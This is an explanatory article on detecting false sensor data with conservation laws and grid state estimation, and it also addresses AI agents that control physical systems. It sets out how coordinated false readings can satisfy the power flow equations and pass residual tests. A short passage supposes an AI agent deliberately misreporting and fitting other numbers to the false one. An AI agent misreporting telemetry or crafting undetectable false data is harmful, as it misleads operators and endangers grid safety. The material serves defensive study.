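# Conservation laws as checks on false data in physical systems run by autonomous agents

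## How a conservation law exposes a false reading

A conservation-law check tests whether measurements from a physical system can all be true together. Energy, mass and electric charge do not appear from nothing or vanish, so whatever a meter records going into a pipe, a wire or a tank must either leave or remain inside. If the readings do not add up, at least one of them is wrong, or the system has a leak or a connection missing from the model. Chemical engineers have run such checks on computers since the early 1960s, mainly to correct meters that drift. Interest has since widened because the errors may be deliberate and because researchers now give the readings to AI agents that act on them, so far mostly in simulation.

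### Conserved quantities and the equations built on them

A conserved quantity is one whose total stays the same whatever happens inside the system. *Conservation of Energy*, a chapter of *The Feynman Lectures on Physics*, explains the idea with a boy who owns 28 indestructible blocks and a mother who counts them every evening. One day she finds only 26, then sees the other two outside an open window. Another day there are 30, because a visiting friend left some of his own. Later the boy refuses to let her open his toy box, so she weighs it. The empty box weighs 16 ounces and each block weighs three, so she can work out how many blocks are inside.

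A conserved total can serve as a check only if someone tracks everything that enters and leaves the system. The fixed total can then be used to work out what is in places nobody can observe. It also makes it hard to misstate one part of the system without changing the sum.

Engineers apply a conservation law to one part of a system by writing a balance equation: what enters minus what leaves equals the change in what is stored. For a water tank, the stored amount can be calculated from the water level. A pipe junction stores nothing, so inflow must equal outflow at every moment.

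A component equation is a weaker kind of rule. It describes how a particular device behaves, such as the power a line carries at given voltages or the flow through a pipe at given pressures. It depends on recorded parameters like the line's impedance (its opposition to current) or the pipe's diameter. Similarly, the mother's count by weighing would be off if someone swapped the toy box for a heavier one, even though no block had moved. Xia (2026), in *Agreement Is Not Assurance*, a study of AI agents on local power grids, points out that the records behind such equations are often wrong. So when a reading disagrees with a component equation, the reading may be false or the record may be out of date. A balance equation uses none of these parameters, but it does require a complete list of the connections.

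### A pipe junction with three meters

In a simple example, one pipe brings 100 litres of water per second into a junction and two pipes carry away 60 and 40. Each pipe has a meter whose random error has a standard deviation of 1 litre per second. Two meters would be enough to determine all three flows, because inflow must equal outflow. The third meter provides redundancy, meaning more readings than the minimum, so the readings can be checked against one another. Without it, each of the two remaining readings would be a critical measurement, one that cannot be checked against any other, and an error in either would go undetected.

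Now suppose the first outflow meter reads 52. The other two meters imply that it should read 100 − 40 = 60. The gap between a reading and the value implied by the physical model and the other readings is called the residual, and here its size is 8. To tell whether that is large, we need to know how far the three meters would disagree through noise alone. NIST's *Combining uncertainty components*, a reference page from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, gives the standard deviation of a sum of quantities with unrelated errors as the square root of the sum of their squared standard deviations. For three meters that each have a standard deviation of 1, that is √3, or about 1.7. A gap of 8 is 4.6 times as large. If the errors follow the usual bell curve, noise would produce a gap at least that large about four times in a million, so the alarm sounds.

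The reading of 52 may be normal for that meter, which perhaps shows 52 every night when demand falls. An alarm limit on that meter alone would not go off. *PIA* (2026), in which a language model writes the detection rules for a plant, starts from the requirement that a detector must flag attacks in which every individual signal stays within its normal range. Detecting such attacks requires comparing readings with one another.

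However, this one equation cannot show which meter is wrong. If only the inflow meter is wrong, the true inflow is 92 litres per second, not the 100 it reads. If only the second outflow meter is wrong, the true flow there is 48, not 40. The residual is 8 in every case. A leak of 8 litres per second at the junction would produce the same readings even if all three meters were accurate.

If the errors were only random, the usual remedy would be to shift all three readings by the smallest amounts that restore the balance, giving 97.3 in and 54.7 and 42.7 out. When one reading is false, this adjustment moves the two correct readings away from their true values and leaves the false one more than 5 too low. The same problem occurs on a larger scale in state estimation, which grid operators use to find the most likely condition of a whole network from many noisy readings and a physical model.

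Additional meters help locate the fault. Suppose the first branch leads to a second junction, where it splits into two flows metered at 35 and 25. The measured inflow there is 52 and the measured outflow is 60, so the balance fails again, by the same amount in the opposite direction. One bad meter on the first branch explains both gaps, while any other explanation needs two separate faults that happen to match.

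The more serious limit is that the balance checks only the total flow leaving a junction, not how it divides between the branches. If the two outflow meters at the first junction read 52 and 48, they add up to 100 and the residual is zero, although both readings are wrong by 8. Altering several readings together so that they still satisfy the physical equations is called coordinated falsification. To expose it here, a defender would need another reading on one of the branches, such as from the meters at the second junction, that the falsifier could not alter.

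### Thresholds and false alarms

Real residuals are almost never exactly zero, so the designer has to set a threshold for how large a residual deserves attention. *Challenges and Opportunities in CPS Security* (2020), a survey of security for computer-controlled physical systems, describes the standard procedure, which is to subtract the estimated value from the measured value and compare this residual with the threshold. The designer chooses the threshold to give a particular rate of false alarms, which are alarms caused by noise alone.

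A common limit is three standard deviations, which for the junction is a gap of about 5.2. According to NIST's *What are Control Charts?*, the chance that noise alone crosses such a limit, in either direction, is 0.0027. With frequent testing, even this small chance produces regular false alarms. Bzik (2024), writing for the standards body ASTM, gives the example of an instrument that takes a measurement every four minutes, or 360 times a day. Chance alone sets off nearly one alarm a day, and only about 38% of days pass without any. If someone at such a plant falsified a reading once a year, operators would have to pick the true alarm out of about 350 false ones.

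Bzik advises widening the limit when there are more alarms than staff can investigate, but keeping it away from any known point of failure. At the junction, a limit of four standard deviations (a gap of 6.9) would cut false alarms to about one every six weeks, but it would also miss more false readings. If someone shifts one meter by 6, each reading has about a two in three chance of exceeding the three-deviation limit and less than a one in three chance of exceeding the four-deviation limit.

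The noise floor is the size below which a false value cannot be distinguished from ordinary measurement error. A shift of 3 on one meter would trip the tighter limit only about one time in ten. But NIST warns that a process can be out of order even when every point lies inside the limits, if the points form a pattern. A lasting shift of 3 would form one, with about 96% of the gaps on the same side of zero instead of the half expected from noise alone. A defender can therefore lower this floor by examining many readings together. This works only if the meters had no lasting bias to begin with, which is a fairly strong assumption in an old plant.

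### What "tamper-evident" promises

The term "tamper evidence" comes from the design of physical devices. An encyclopedia entry, *Tamper Evidence*, defines it as the use of techniques which ensure that tampering leaves an irreversible physical change that a later audit can observe. The entry distinguishes it from tamper resistance, tamper detection and tamper response. For example, a broken seal on a jar shows that the jar has been opened, but the seal does not prevent anyone from opening it or identify who did.

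A balance check is meant to reveal falsified data. It does not prevent anyone from altering a reading, identify who altered it, or even establish that anyone did. Xia points out that intent cannot be inferred from corrupted grid data, because malicious and accidental changes to a parameter look the same.

A conservation law is also less reliable than a seal at revealing tampering. A seal stays broken once someone breaks it, but a gap between two readings can be found later only if someone stored both. As the pair 52 and 48 shows, false readings can also still balance. How well the law exposes false readings in a given system depends largely on the system's independent evidence, meaning readings whose source and path the party under suspicion cannot alter.

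### Agents that act on false data and agents that report it

An autonomous agent in a physical system is software that reads telemetry (measurements sent from remote instruments), computes what to do and commands equipment without a person approving each step. *A-CPES* (2026), a proposed framework for such agents in energy systems, contrasts them with existing grid automation, where each tool does one job and none of them starts a task, plans it and follows it through.

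*Toward Self-Adaptive Physical AI* (Kaushik, Tan and Yu, 2026) describes a team of agents that managed a simulated wheat field for 241 days. The agents read the weather, soil moisture and nutrient levels, decided when to irrigate or fertilise, and reviewed the results before deciding again. The components that read the field follow fixed rules and contain no language model, so that they cannot invent a measurement. Just before execution, another fixed check confirms that the action and its amount are permitted. This guards against a garbled or excessive command but not against a false soil-moisture reading, because the amount of water a dry field needs is still permitted when the field is wet.

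That situation is easily confused with a second, in which an agent acts on data that someone else has falsified. At the same junction, an agent might have to keep 60 litres per second flowing in the first branch, where someone has made the meter read 8 too low. The agent sees 52 and opens the valve until the meter shows 60, by which time the true flow is 68. Its reasoning is sound at each step. The meters on the other two pipes still record the true flows, so anyone who computes the balance at any point will find the gap of 8.

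In the other situation, the instruments are right and the agent reports something false. *GridAnchor* (Bahi and Masrur, 2026), a study of AI agents on a simulated power grid, defines a claim as a value that a particular agent asserts about a particular quantity, place and time, without stating its uncertainty. The paper distinguishes false claims from cyberattacks that corrupt the measurements from outside, since an agent can make a false claim even when its readings are correct. If an instrument measures the same quantity, comparing the claim with the reading is enough. If none does, as with the voltage at an unmetered point, the claim has to be checked against the physical equations.

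Bahi and Masrur are concerned with errors, but an agent could also misreport on purpose. The balance is calculated the same way in both cases. Deliberate misreporting is probably harder to detect, because a deceptive agent may choose the other numbers to fit the false one, which an agent that errs has no reason to do.

The two situations also overlap. The agents that Bahi and Masrur study work in a chain: one forecasts demand and renewable output, a second estimates voltages, and a third sets batteries and limits generation. Each treats what it receives from the others as if it were a measurement, so a false claim by the forecaster becomes false data for the next agent. Which readings a defender has to protect depends on where the falsehood enters. The check can catch a falsified meter if it has readings that travel by a route the falsifier does not control, but to catch an agent's false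 claim it needs readings that the agent cannot alter. There may be very few of those if the agent also collects and forwards the plant's telemetry.

### The joint guidance of December 2025

On 3 December 2025, nine agencies from seven countries, including the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), published voluntary guidance that addresses part of this problem, *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. Operational technology means the programmable systems that monitor or control physical equipment, such as industrial control systems.

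The guidance recommends that operators control who can view or modify the measurements and engineering records that AI systems use. It also recommends sending data out of the control network for the AI to read, so that the AI has no standing connection into that network. These measures protect the readings at their source, before any balance check is run.

The agencies write that large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in these settings. They want a human in the loop wherever AI actively controls equipment, and logs that record the AI's inputs and outputs under its own identity. They also advise operators to learn how a system's false positives compare with the rate of real events, which is Bzik's problem again. The advice closest to a conservation check is to train staff to check AI output against other sensors, such as temperature or voltage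 readings, or against their own senses. The document does not specify how independent those sensors should be.

It recommends that operators set fail-safe thresholds for performance and safety, below which the plant reverts to conventional automation or manual control. It also recommends that they update their existing safety and incident response procedures to cover the new ways an AI system can fail and how to bypass or replace it.

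The guidance describes language models as typically working in the business layers of a company, on data exported from the control network, with simpler predictive models closer to the machinery. An agent that reads telemetry and commands valves falls well outside that description. In May 2026, CISA and agencies from Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom followed with *Careful Adoption of Agentic AI Services*. It is the first cybersecurity guidance from those five nations specifically on AI agents, according to a law firm's summary, Mayer Brown's *Multi Agency Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Systems* (2026).

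## Power grids: testing meter readings against the power flow equations

A power grid is a network of junctions, which engineers call buses. As with water at a pipe junction, the electric charge that flows into a bus must flow out. Meters across the grid send readings to a control centre every few seconds, together with the status of switches and circuit breakers. Operators use this data to see the current flows and to work out what would happen if a line or a power station failed in the next few minutes. This second task, called contingency analysis, needs a complete and consistent picture of the network. State estimation produces that picture, and because it compares every reading with the others, it also gives operators a test for false ones.

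### Kirchhoff's laws and the equation for a line

Kirchhoff's current law is the balance equation for charge at a bus. Multiplying the currents by the bus voltage gives a balance equation for power, in which the injection (generation minus demand at the bus) equals the total power leaving along its lines. Under Kirchhoff's voltage law, the voltage differences around any closed loop add up to zero. This follows from the conservation of energy, since a charge that returns to its starting point cannot have gained any energy.

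How power divides between two routes to the same place depends on the lines, so calculating it requires a component equation as well as the two laws. An alternating voltage has a magnitude V and a phase angle θ, which measures how far its oscillation is ahead of or behind that at a reference bus. On a line with negligible resistance, the power flowing from bus 1 to bus 2 is V₁V₂ sin(θ₁ − θ₂) divided by the line's reactance, the part of its impedance that matters most on long transmission lines. *Analysis of the Largest Normalized Residual Test Robustness* (Carvalho and Bretas, 2013) gives the full versions, which also cover transformers and reactive power (power that surges back and forth without doing work). The injection at a bus is the sum of the flows on all its lines. The equations for flows and injections are together called the power flow equations.

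The reactance in the line equation comes from a database, and according to D'Antona of the Politecnico di Milano, such recorded parameters are often less accurate than the meter readings. Yet state estimators normally assume that the parameters have no errors, as Zhu and Abur (2006) point out in *Identification of Network Parameter Errors*. They also mention that a bus with no generation and no demand must, by the conservation law, have an injection of exactly zero, which the estimator can use as a perfect measurement. There is no meter to tamper with, but an unrecorded connection would make the value wrong.

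For quick calculations, engineers often use a linear approximation called the DC model, although it describes alternating current. It sets every voltage magnitude to 1, treats the angle differences as small and ignores losses, so the flow on a line is (θ₁ − θ₂) divided by the reactance. The approximation is less accurate on large grids, but its arithmetic is short enough to follow by hand.

In a simple example, three buses are joined in a triangle by lines that each have a reactance of 1. Bus 1 generates 1.0 unit of power, bus 2 draws 0.2 and bus 3 draws 0.8. The flows are then 0.4 from bus 1 to bus 2, 0.6 from bus 1 to bus 3 and 0.2 from bus 2 to bus 3. These measurements allow two checks. First, the injection at bus 1 must equal the sum of the two flows leaving it (1.0 = 0.4 + 0.6), which is a pure balance equation. Second, the flow from 1 to 3 must equal the flow from 1 to 2 plus the flow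 from 2 to 3 (0.6 = 0.4 + 0.2), because both routes span the same angle difference. This loop check holds only if the three reactances are equal and all three lines are in service.

### From readings to an estimated state

By the mid-1960s, computers could just about solve the power flow equations, and operations engineers wanted to use live measurements as inputs. But the calculation did not converge when they supplied all the readings, because every reading contained some noise and no set of voltages could satisfy all the equations exactly. Fred Schweppe of MIT recognized this and treated the task as estimation. *Power System Static-State Estimation, Part I* (Schweppe and Wildes, 1970) defines a grid's static state as the voltage magnitudes and angles at all its buses, and presents an algorithm that estimates this state from redundant meter readings.

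The model is z = h(x) + e, where z is the list of m readings, x is the list of n unknown voltages and angles, h is the set of power flow equations that gives the readings perfect meters would show, and e is the list of meter errors. A grid with N buses has 2N − 1 unknowns because one angle is the reference, defined as zero. *Topology-Transferable Detection of Deep-Learning False Data Injection Attacks Through Residual-Energy Separation* (2026) uses the same model and notes that h depends on the line parameters, the placement of the meters and the topology, meaning which lines connect which buses at that moment.

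Weighted least squares estimates the state of the grid from all the readings together. For each meter, it takes the difference between the reading and the value that a candidate state implies, divides it by that meter's standard deviation σ, and squares the result. The estimate is the state that minimizes J, the sum of these squares. Dividing by σ gives more accurate meters more influence. If the errors are independent and normally distributed, the estimate is also the most likely state given the readings. *State Estimation as In-context Tabular Prediction* (Jolotia and Pareek, 2026) describes weighted least squares as still the standard method.

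The equations in the full alternating-current model are nonlinear, so the computer solves them iteratively. It starts from a guess, commonly all magnitudes at 1 and all angles at zero, then solves a linear approximation of the equations near that guess to find a correction. It repeats this from each corrected guess until the corrections are negligible. A lecture from the Swedish university KTH says this takes one to two seconds for a network of 3,000 buses. The linear model needs only one step.

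In the linear model, the three-bus grid has two unknowns, the angles at buses 2 and 3. Suppose it has four meters, one on each line and one for the injection at bus 1, each with a standard deviation of 0.01. Three of them read correctly, but the meter on the line from bus 1 to bus 3 reads 0.70 instead of 0.60.

For this grid, least squares amounts to averaging. The readings give three values for the flow from bus 1 to bus 3: the direct reading of 0.70, the route through bus 2 (0.4 + 0.2 = 0.6) and the balance at bus 1 (1.0 − 0.4 = 0.6). Their average is 0.633. The flow from bus 1 to bus 2 also has three values: 0.4 from its own meter, 0.7 − 0.2 = 0.5 around the loop and 1.0 − 0.7 = 0.3 from the balance. The false reading makes the second value too high and the third too low by the same amount, so the average is still correct at 0.4.

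### The chi-square test

The minimised sum J measures how much the readings still disagree after the estimator has found the best fit. If the errors are normally distributed, J follows the chi-square distribution with m − n degrees of freedom and has an average value of m − n, which is the number of readings beyond the minimum needed to estimate the grid's state.

*False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids* (Liu, Ning and Reiter, 2011) describes how the chosen false-alarm rate again sets the threshold. With four readings and two unknowns, the threshold for a 1% rate is 9.21. The squared residuals in the example add up to 0.00667, and dividing by 0.01² gives a J of 66.7. Noise would produce a value that large with a probability of about three in a thousand trillion.

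Even at a 1% rate, an estimator that runs every five minutes would raise about three false alarms a day. Bzik describes the same problem for industrial instruments.

The test also doesn't identify which reading is false, and it can detect false readings only if they disagree with the equations. Liu and colleagues showed that someone who knows the network and controls enough meters can build false data that satisfies the linear equations, leaving J unchanged.

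### The largest normalised residual

To find the false meter, engineers divide each residual by the standard deviation that noise alone would give it, then compare the results. Raw residuals are not directly comparable, because readings with more influence on the estimate naturally have smaller residuals. The standard deviation is 0.0082 for the line from 1 to 3, and 0.0058 for the injection and for the line from 2 to 3.

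| Quantity | True value | Meter reading | Estimate | Residual | Normalised residual (size) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flow from 1 to 2 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.400 | 0 | 0 |
| Flow from 1 to 3 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.633 | 0.067 | 8.2 |
| Flow from 2 to 3 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.233 | −0.033 | 5.8 |
| Injection at bus 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.033 | −0.033 | 5.8 |

The false meter has the largest normalised residual, 8.2. Two correct meters also far exceed the customary limit of 3, because the false reading shifted the estimate away from them, so removing every reading above the limit would also discard correct readings. The usual rule, which Liu and colleagues trace to a 1970 paper by Schweppe and co-authors, is to remove only the reading with the largest normalised residual, rerun the estimation and repeat until the test passes. Here the test passes after one removal. The other three readings agree exactly,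 J falls to zero and the estimate for the missing flow is 0.60.

JuliaGrid's *Bad Data Analysis*, a software tutorial, runs the same procedure on a three-bus grid with the full equations. Two power meters at one bus read −0.5 and 3.1. J is about 69,600, against a threshold of about 10, and the reading of 3.1 has the largest normalised residual, 261. Removing that reading lowers the largest normalised residual to 1.1, below the tutorial's limit of 4. The error is big enough to find without a statistical test, but the example shows that one false reading can account for nearly all the disagreement.

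Carvalho and Bretas cite earlier proofs that a single false reading always has the largest normalised residual, but these proofs assume that every other reading is exact and every meter has backup. On a simulated six-bus grid with 33 readings for 11 unknowns, they found that the rule identified the false meter when the other readings were exact. When they added ordinary noise to those readings, an error in the reading for the line from bus 2 to bus 3 gave the injection meter at bus 1 the largest residual. With an error of six standard deviations on a 14-bus grid with 81 readings, the rule identified the right meter in one run and the wrong one in another.

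Carvalho and Bretas conclude that the test fails many times, but they report only a handful of runs, too few to estimate a failure rate. They also count as failures two runs in which noise alone pushed a residual over the limit of 3. With 81 residuals to check, noise would do this to at least one of them in roughly one run in five. The misidentifications are more serious, because removing a correct meter leaves the false one in place with one fewer reading to check it against.

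Several false readings at once are harder still to handle. Jolotia and Pareek shifted every measurement at six randomly chosen buses, and the flows on the attached lines, by eight standard deviations in random directions. Even with the chi-square and largest-residual tests running, the error in the estimated angles grew to between 2.5 and 12.7 times its normal size, depending on the grid. With their own alternative, a pretrained model that predicts the state from a table of past readings and past estimates, the error grew to between 1.8 and 5 times its normal size. However, the model had a history free of false data. It also doesn't use the power flow equations, so its added robustness comes from the resemblance to past conditions and not from a test against physics.

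### Readings that no other reading can check

In the example, the meter was wrong by 0.10 but its residual was only 0.067. The other third of the error went into the estimate, because the false reading was one of the three values averaged. For the injection meter and the meter on the line from 2 to 3, two thirds of any error goes into the estimate and only one third appears in the residual. The noise floor therefore differs between meters. An error of about 0.037 on the line from 1 to 3 has an even chance of being caught by the limit of 3, but on the line from 2 to 3 the error has to be about 0.052.

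At some meters, which engineers call leverage points, almost the whole error disappears in this way. A gross error there pulls the estimate onto itself, as Jolotia and Pareek put it, and escapes the residual tests.

The extreme case is a critical measurement, which *Computing Critical k-tuples in Power Networks* (Sou, Sandberg and Johansson, 2012) defines as a reading whose loss would make the network unobservable, meaning that the remaining readings would no longer determine the state. Since no other reading determines the quantity it measures, the estimate always equals the reading, and the residual is zero whatever the meter shows.

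If the meter on the line from 2 to 3 is removed from the three-bus grid, only the balance at bus 1 is left as a check. J is 33.3 against a threshold of 6.63, so the test still detects an error, but all three normalised residuals are 5.8 and, as at the pipe junction, they don't show which reading is false. Sou and colleagues call such a pair of meters a critical set: the network's state can still be estimated without either one, but not without both, and an error in one of them is detectable but not identifiable. If the injection meter is also removed, each of the two remaining readings is critical. The false 0.70 becomes the estimate, and the operator also sees 0.3 on the line from 2 to 3 and 1.1 generated at bus 1, all with residuals of zero.

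Adding a meter does not help if it goes in the wrong place. Suppose the grid has a meter at each end of the line from 1 to 2 and one on the line from 1 to 3. These give three readings for two unknowns, but the meter on the line from 1 to 3 is still critical because the other two measure the same flow. Jolotia and Pareek found the same problem on larger grids. On a simulated 118-bus grid with half its meters gone, least squares returned no estimate, although 362 readings remained for 235 unknowns. On a 33-bus local network without loops, losing the meters around a single bus made the estimated angles worse than a historical average, and the bad-data tests did not detect the problem.

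Planners can look for these weak points before an error occurs. Sou and colleagues extend the idea to groups of any size k, where losing all k meters makes the network unobservable but losing fewer of them does not. Finding the smallest such group that includes a given meter means searching through combinations, which soon becomes slow, so they developed a fast approximate method as well as an exact one. Planners can use the results to find where an additional meter would help most.

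### When the model is wrong and the meters are right

The residual compares readings with a model, which the discussion so far has assumed is correct. *Static state estimation in electric power systems* (Schweppe and Handschin, 1974) lists four sources of error, two of them in the model: small random errors in metering and communication, uncertain parameter values, bad data from failed meters or links, and a wrong picture of the network's structure from faulty switch and breaker information. The first of the paper's four steps is to hypothesise that structure, so a large residual is evidence against the hypothesis as well as against the readings.

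In the three-bus grid, a structural error can make correct readings look false. Suppose the line from 2 to 3 disconnects while the control centre's model still shows it in service. Demand is unchanged, so 0.2 now flows from 1 to 2, 0.8 flows from 1 to 3 and nothing flows from 2 to 3. All four meters read correctly. The balance at bus 1 holds, since 0.2 + 0.8 = 1.0, but the loop check fails by 0.6.

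Least squares on the outdated model gives a J of 1,200. The normalised residuals are 34.6 for the meter on the line from 2 to 3, 24.5 for the other two line meters and 0 for the injection. The usual rule therefore removes the meter on the dead line, even though that meter was correctly reading zero. The remaining three readings agree exactly with the outdated model, so the test passes and the operator sees a flow of 0.6 on a line that is out of service.

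A meter on the demand at bus 2 would have prevented this. It would have shown that bus 2 draws 0.2, exactly what arrives from bus 1, so none flows on to bus 3. This check is a balance equation that uses no line parameters, and its result is evidence for the suspected meter and against the model. Without the demand reading, operators in the control room cannot distinguish a false meter reading from a false line status.

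### The blackout of 14 August 2003

This problem affected a real state estimator on the day of one of North America's largest power failures. The blackout began shortly after 4 p.m. Eastern time and affected an estimated 50 million people and 61,800 megawatts of demand in eight US states and Ontario, according to the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Interim Report* (2003). It started in northern Ohio, on the network of the utility FirstEnergy. The Midwest ISO, a regional body that monitored many utilities' grids, was responsible for warning FirstEnergy of trouble that the utility's own staff had not seen. It normally ran its state estimator every five minutes and its contingency analysis less often.

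At about 12:15 the estimator produced a solution whose mismatch was outside the acceptable range. Staff traced this to a 230-kilovolt line between Bloomington and Denois Creek in Indiana. The line was out of service, but nobody had yet set up the automatic link that should have sent its status to the estimator. An analyst corrected the status by hand and had a good solution at 13:00 and a contingency analysis at 13:07.

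While looking for the fault, the analyst had switched off the trigger that ran the estimator every five minutes. The analyst forgot to switch it back on and went to lunch, believing the system was working normally again.

Two important pieces of equipment failed while it was off. At 13:31 Eastlake 5, a 597-megawatt generating unit on the shore of Lake Erie, shut down. At 14:02 the 345-kilovolt line from Stuart to Atlanta, in southern Ohio, touched a tree and disconnected. Another utility owned that line, and PJM, a neighbouring coordinator, was responsible for it. Its status did not feed automatically into the Midwest ISO's model either.

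Staff noticed at about 14:40 that the estimator was not running. They restored the trigger, but the estimator could not find a solution because the model included a line that no longer carried power, which contradicted the measured flows. A system engineer suspected the Stuart–Atlanta line and raised this at 15:09, but an operator mistakenly replied that the line was in service. The engineer spent another twenty minutes trying to make the readings fit a model with the line in place. At about 15:29 the operator telephoned PJM and learned that the line was out. Once the model showed the line as out, the estimator found a solution.

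A manual contingency analysis succeeded at 15:41, and both tools were back in automatic operation by 16:04. Two minutes later FirstEnergy lost its line from Sammis to Star, and the failure began to spread across the region.

The meters had been right all afternoon. The readings did disagree with the model, as the mismatch at 12:15 and the failure to solve at 14:40 showed, but both times the model was wrong. A telephone call to the people who could see the line's actual status provided the independent evidence that settled the matter. The operator's confident answer at 15:09 was not based on any such evidence, and it wasted about twenty minutes.

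The lost hours' contribution to the blackout is less certain. Later simulations showed that the Stuart–Atlanta outage had no significant electrical effect on FirstEnergy's network, so it mattered only because it disabled the estimator. Investigators gave more weight to computer failures in FirstEnergy's own control room and to lines that touched overgrown trees. FirstEnergy's alarm software had stopped working just after 14:14, and no one there realised it. Some of the control room's paper charts kept printing the last valid value as a flat line, and there is no sign that anyone noticed.

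The network was secure until 15:05, when FirstEnergy lost the first of its 345-kilovolt lines. After that it could not have withstood certain further failures, and a working contingency analysis could have shown this. By about 15:46 the only remedy left was to cut off at least 1,500 megawatts of demand around Cleveland and Akron, and even that may have been too late. A timely warning would therefore have given operators about forty minutes to act. It is doubtful that they would have done so, because FirstEnergy's staff were discounting reports from neighbouring control rooms that conflicted with their own outdated screens.

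### Checking the network model itself

In August 2003, the Midwest ISO still regarded its estimator as under development. FMLink's *Improved state estimator gives Midwest ISO comprehensive view of power grid* (2004) reported that a new one, covering an area from Pennsylvania to Nebraska, was in operation by the end of that year. Estimators elsewhere have continued to fail occasionally. NERC's *Importance of State Estimator Save Cases and Troubleshooting Guide* (2015) describes one that did not solve for 37 minutes, which also stopped contingency analysis. NERC, which sets reliability standards for the North American grid, now requires an assessment of the grid every 30 minutes. During the 37-minute failure, operators could still see the raw readings and control the equipment, and their regional coordinator's estimator kept working. NERC's *Loss of State Estimator due to Contradicting Information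 from Dual ICCP Clusters* (2020) describes a failure caused by a conflict between two sets of servers that exchanged data with other control centres. That operator used a simpler calculation instead and asked its coordinator to watch for contingencies.

A second estimator in another organisation is useful in such cases, but it may rely on the same wrong record, so utilities also look for errors in the model directly. Engineers at ERCOT, the Texas grid operator, use several tools for this, including the estimator's own results (Chen, Sarma and colleagues, 2010). If a residual around one line persists in all weathers and at all levels of demand, it is more likely to come from a wrong parameter than from noise.

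Generalised state estimation, reviewed in *Exploiting sparse structures and synergy designs to advance situational awareness* (2024), is a more systematic approach. The ordinary method assumes the reported status of every switch is correct. The generalised method treats each status as a measurement that may be false, estimates it along with the voltages and tests its residual. Recent versions minimise the sum of the absolute errors instead of the sum of their squares. Large errors then affect the estimate less, and the residuals tend to concentrate on the few items that are wrong. In the original three-bus example, with one false meter, this gives the true flows and a single nonzero residual of 0.10, on the meter that reads 0.70. Searching directly for the right combination of switch positions takes much more computation, because the number of combinations multiplies when several statuses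 are wrong.

Even the generalised method needs the right kind of redundancy. With the line from 2 to 3 out of service and only the four original meters, one false switch status or one false flow meter would explain the readings equally well. The two form a critical set, and the meter on the demand at bus 2 would again distinguish them. This redundancy matters more when software acts on the result and no operator is there to telephone the neighbouring control room, because a wrong network record can also cause errors in a safety gate that uses it to approve an agent's actions.

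## Coordinated false data on the power grid and the defences against it

The residual tests check whether the readings agree with the power flow equations, so false readings that satisfy the equations pass. Power engineers had long known that related errors can mislead the tests, and that removing the reading with the largest normalised residual works well only when errors are unrelated. Liu and colleagues, in a 2009 conference paper and its longer 2011 version, were the first to study systematically what an attacker could achieve by exploiting this weakness.

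### False readings that describe another possible state

In the linear model the readings are z = Hx + e, where H is the table of coefficients that converts the bus angles x into the readings perfect meters would show. If the true angles moved by some amount c, the readings would change by Hc. Suppose someone adds exactly Hc to the readings while the grid stays as it is. The least-squares estimate x̂ then moves by c, and the residual is

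(z + Hc) − H(x̂ + c) = z − Hx̂.

The added terms cancel, so every meter's residual is the same as with the true readings. The chi-square test and the largest-residual test therefore give the same results. A stricter threshold would only add false alarms.

In the three-bus grid, bus 2 draws 0.2 and bus 3 draws 0.8. If each drew 0.5 instead, the meters would show 0.5 on each line from bus 1, zero on the line between buses 2 and 3, and the same injection of 1.0. An operator who receives these four readings cannot tell from the residuals whether demand has shifted or three of the readings are false.

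The result assumes that the falsifier knows H, including the current topology, and can alter the right meters. Liu and colleagues regard both conditions as demanding. Maintenance and unexpected outages often change the topology, and normally only the control centre has the current version. Many of the meters are inside protected substations. The linear model also becomes inaccurate on large grids, which limits the effect of falsification based on it. The harm also depends on how people use the estimate, and experienced operators may notice something odd. That safeguard is missing where software acts on the data directly, as when false solar telemetry misleads an AI agent.

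In *Limits of Residual-Based Detection for Physically Consistent False Data Injection*, Xiao and Weng (2026) found that residual tests using the full nonlinear equations can also fail to distinguish physically consistent false readings from true ones. They found that this limit does not depend on how much the falsifier knows about the particular grid.

### How many meters would have to be false together

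A defender can measure how exposed each reading is with a security index. *On Security Indices for State Estimators in Power Networks* (Sandberg, Teixeira and Johansson, 2010) defines a meter's index as the smallest number of meters, including itself, that must be falsified together to change its reading without changing the residuals. A critical measurement has an index of 1. In the three-bus grid, all four meters have an index of 3. Removing the meter on the line from 2 to 3 lowers the index of the other three to 2, and also removing the injection meter lowers the index of the remaining two to 1. A meter's index equals the size of the smallest critical group containing it, which Sou and colleagues compute.

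Even grids with many spare readings often have low indices. In a four-bus example with five meters, Sandberg and colleagues found indices between 1 and 3. The estimate of one quantity drew on four readings, but two false readings were enough to change it unnoticed. On a 14-bus test grid with 54 meters, more than a real grid would have, their measure of redundancy again failed to predict how many meters an attacker would have to falsify. Redundancy did increase the total size of the false changes required, which helps somewhat because large changes are more likely to fall outside the range where the linear approximation holds.

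Dán and Sandberg (2010), in *Stealth Attacks and Protection Schemes for State Estimators in Power Systems*, compared the 14-bus grid with a 118-bus grid that had 490 meters. On both, an attacker had to change only six other readings to falsify most readings unnoticed. The extra 436 meters made little difference because each power flow equation involves only neighbouring buses, so an attacker can confine the false readings to one neighbourhood. Liu and colleagues found something similar on a 300-bus grid with 1,122 meters, where an attacker had to tamper with ten meters in most cases to falsify one chosen angle.

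Teixeira, Dán and colleagues (2010), in *A Cyber Security Study of a SCADA Energy Management System*, calculated the indices for a virtual grid with 40 lines. About a third of the readings had an index of 3 or 4, and another third between 6 and 10. Some had no finite index, which means no combination of false readings could change them unnoticed. The exact zero injections that the software uses alongside the meters help rule out such combinations. Adding every possible meter raised many indices but made none of the finite ones infinite.

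Calculating a security index requires an accurate network model and computing time, but no new equipment. Hendrickx, Johansson and colleagues (2014), in *Efficient Computations of a Security Index for False Data Attacks*, proved that the problem is NP-hard in general, so no known method is fast for every grid. They also identified cases that can be solved efficiently, including grids where every flow and injection has a meter. The index does not itself protect the grid, but a utility can use it to decide where to spend money on protection.

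### Protecting the meters that fix the state

Bobba, Rogers and colleagues (2010) showed in *Detecting False Data Injection Attacks on DC State Estimation* that a defender must protect at least a set of basic measurements to detect this kind of falsification, and that protecting such a set is enough. A basic set contains just enough readings to determine the state. Once these are protected, each remaining meter has only one value that agrees with them, so any false value can be detected. If the protected readings don't determine the state, someone could make all the other meters fit a wrong one.

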